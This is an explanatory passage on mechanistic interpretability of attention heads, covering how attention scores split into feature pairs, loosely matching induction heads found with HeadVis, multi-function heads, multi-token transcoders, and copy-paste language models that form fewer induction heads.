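In the "Aunt Sally" example, the graph had a strong edge from "Sally" in the first sentence to the prediction of "Sally" at the end. This edge showed where the answer came from but not why the model had picked that word. A feature that marks "Sally" as an aunt's name could be essential for drawing attention to the word, but the graph would have no edge for that effect. The graph also summed the contributions of all heads, so it did not show which heads had carried the name.

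### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

Kamath and colleagues recovered the missing information by writing the residual stream at each position as a sum of features. If $f_m(i)$ is the strength of feature $m$ at position $i$, and $d_m$ is its direction, the attention score is approximately

$$x_i^\top W_{QK}\,x_j \approx \sum_{m,n} f_m(i)\,f_n(j)\;d_m^\top W_{QK}\,d_n.$$

Each term pairs a feature at the attending position with a feature at the position it attends to. The sum is exact because it also includes terms for a constant bias and for anything the features don't capture.

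One of their prompts mentions an "Aunt Mary Sue" and ends with "Aunt Mary", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sue". The table uses invented numbers to illustrate the pattern they found in the heads that attend from the second "Mary" to "Sue".

| Feature at the second "Mary" | Feature at "Sue": follows "Mary" | Feature at "Sue": name of an aunt or uncle |
|---|---|---|
| The word "Mary" | 3.0 | 0.1 |
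| Name of an aunt or uncle | 0.2 | 2.0 |

The four terms add up to a score of 5.3. Ordinary induction, which matches "Mary" with the record that "Mary" came before "Sue", contributes 3.0, and a match between categories contributes 2.0. The other two terms are close to zero, so the two matches work independently, and losing one would leave most of the other in place. Kamath and colleagues also found that the constant bias makes these heads favor names whatever the current word is.

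The method also gives an unexpected account of the earlier step. In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the heads that carry "Aunt" forward to "Sally" match a first name at the current position with a title such as "Aunt" or "Mr." at the earlier one. They serve the same function as a previous-token head, but their attention depends at least partly on the kind of word. Kamath and colleagues did not analyse the effect of position, which probably matters when a text contains several titles.

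To find out which heads use these matches, they calculated each head's share of an edge in the graph. For a feature $s$ at position $j$ that contributes to a feature $t$ at position $i$, the share of head $h$ is

$$f_s(j)\,f_t(i)\;\big(d_t^\top W_{OV}^{h}\,d_s\big)\,A_{ij}^{h}.$$

This becomes unmanageable if the two features are many layers apart, because the number of possible routes through the heads multiplies with each layer. The researchers therefore trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer of attention.

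A position's score alone still does not determine how much attention it receives, because positions compete in the softmax. If another position scored 8, "Sue", which scored 5.3, would get only about 6% of the attention the two share. The method can list the terms for every position, but researchers have to look for important competitors by hand. The features also miss part of the residual stream, and in some of the examples this unexplained part hid the earlier steps.

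Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) pursue the same aim in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* by looking for small subspaces in which queries and keys match. Their components resemble the low-dimensional channels in GPT-2 small, and each is associated with an interpretable property.

### Loose matching with ordinary copying

Feature pairs explain a head's behaviour on one prompt, which may not be typical. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) built a tool to examine the heads of Claude 3.5 Haiku over a wide range of text. They found induction heads throughout the model. Those in early layers mostly match exact tokens, while many in the middle layers make looser matches, such as a translation, an antonym or the corresponding item in another list.

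One of these heads matches rhymes. In a poem with a line ending in "dream", the head attends from the end of a later "gleam" to the line break that followed "dream". The main pair of features in its QK circuit links an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a line break after an "ee" sound. Its OV circuit copies the line break. The head differs from a literal induction head only in what counts as a match.

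Random-token tests may give low scores to heads with looser matching, because random tokens contain no rhymes or translations for them to match. Xu therefore removed the induction heads that match tokens literally from the three smaller models, but may have left those with looser matching in place.

The visible tokens can be a poor guide to what a head is responding to. In a passage about Zambia, another head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a", with a weight of 0.87. An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to that "a", and the later head, which tends to link places that do not belong together, responded to it. When Luger and colleagues changed "Ivory Coast" to "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. The two heads are linked in the same way as a previous-token head and an induction head.

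### When one head is not one function

A single head can also perform several unrelated tasks. Luger and colleagues describe one that attends from the last part of a split word to the first, from "776" to "1" in the year 1776, and from one line break to the previous one. The head's queries, keys and outputs form separate clusters for the three tasks. Unlike a neuron, which writes along one direction, a head can write along many, so later components can distinguish between its tasks.

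Kamath and colleagues had to alter many heads in the "Aunt Sally" experiment, which suggests that one function is also sometimes spread over many heads.

A post on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes a method that takes this sharing into account. Multi-token transcoders replace an attention layer with features, each of which has its own attention pattern, mixed from those of the layer's heads:

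$$A^{(m)} = \sum_h w_{m,h}\,A^{h}.$$

Here $w_{m,h}$ is the weight of head $h$ for feature $m$. A feature that copies names could use five heads, and one of those heads could also contribute to a feature for dates. In this description, the layer performs induction, and "the induction head" is a convenient name for the case where one head does most of it.

Researchers do not yet know how often the simpler description fails. When several heads each perform induction, each head can still be understood on its own. A harder case would be a function that researchers can recognise only by looking at several heads together. Luger and colleagues suspect that such functions exist but know of no confirmed example in a real language model.

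### Giving a model a separate way to copy

Another way to find out what induction heads are for is to give a model a component that does the copying for them. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, trained models of up to 1.7 billion parameters with such a component next to the usual output layer. It works in three steps:

1. From the final-layer vectors, the component calculates a weight for every position in the text so far, much as an attention head does.
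2. It adds up the weights of positions that hold the same token, which gives a probability for each token in the text.
3. The model mixes these probabilities with those from the ordinary output layer:

$$p(v) = (1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{LM}}(v) + \lambda\,p_{\text{copy}}(v).$$

The model sets $\lambda$ separately for each prediction. Suppose that after "plum river desk plum" the ordinary output gives "river" a probability of 0.3, the copying component gives it 0.9, and $\lambda$ is 0.8. The final probability is then 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.78.

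Godey and Artzi counted induction heads using a sequence of 64 random tokens followed by an exact copy. They counted a head as an induction head if, on average, it gave more than 0.3 of its attention to the right positions. The 1.7-billion-parameter models with the copying component had 4 such heads, while ordinary models of the same size had 13 to 15. The models with the copying component also copied better, despite having fewer induction heads. On sequences of 2,048 tokens, those with access to the full context repeated the second half almost perfectly, while the ordinary full-attention model did worse than uniform guessing.

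The simplest explanation is that most induction heads in an ordinary model serve to copy tokens to the output, so fewer form when another component does this. But the copying component affects only the final prediction. It cannot pass a later head the information that "John" has already appeared, as heads 5.5 and 6.9 do in GPT-2 small, or supply "32" to an MLP that computes a larger number. The remaining four heads may serve purposes like these. They could also help the copying component find the right position, since its keys and queries depend on the output of earlier layers.

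The drop from 13–15 heads to 4 may also overstate how many heads copying needs. Godey and Artzi argue that the ordinary output layer makes copying hard to learn because it passes back less than 1% of the training signal (measured by the size of the gradient). The copying component gives this signal a second path. Most of the benefit disappeared when they stopped the signal on that path from reaching the rest of the model. Ordinary models may therefore form many imperfect induction heads partly because they learn copying inefficiently.

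Godey and Artzi counted heads by their attention and did not remove any, so weaker heads below the threshold may still contribute. Removing the four remaining heads and testing the model on both repeated text and IOI would help distinguish between the explanations. If the heads mainly inform later components, removing them should reduce performance on IOI more than on plain copying.
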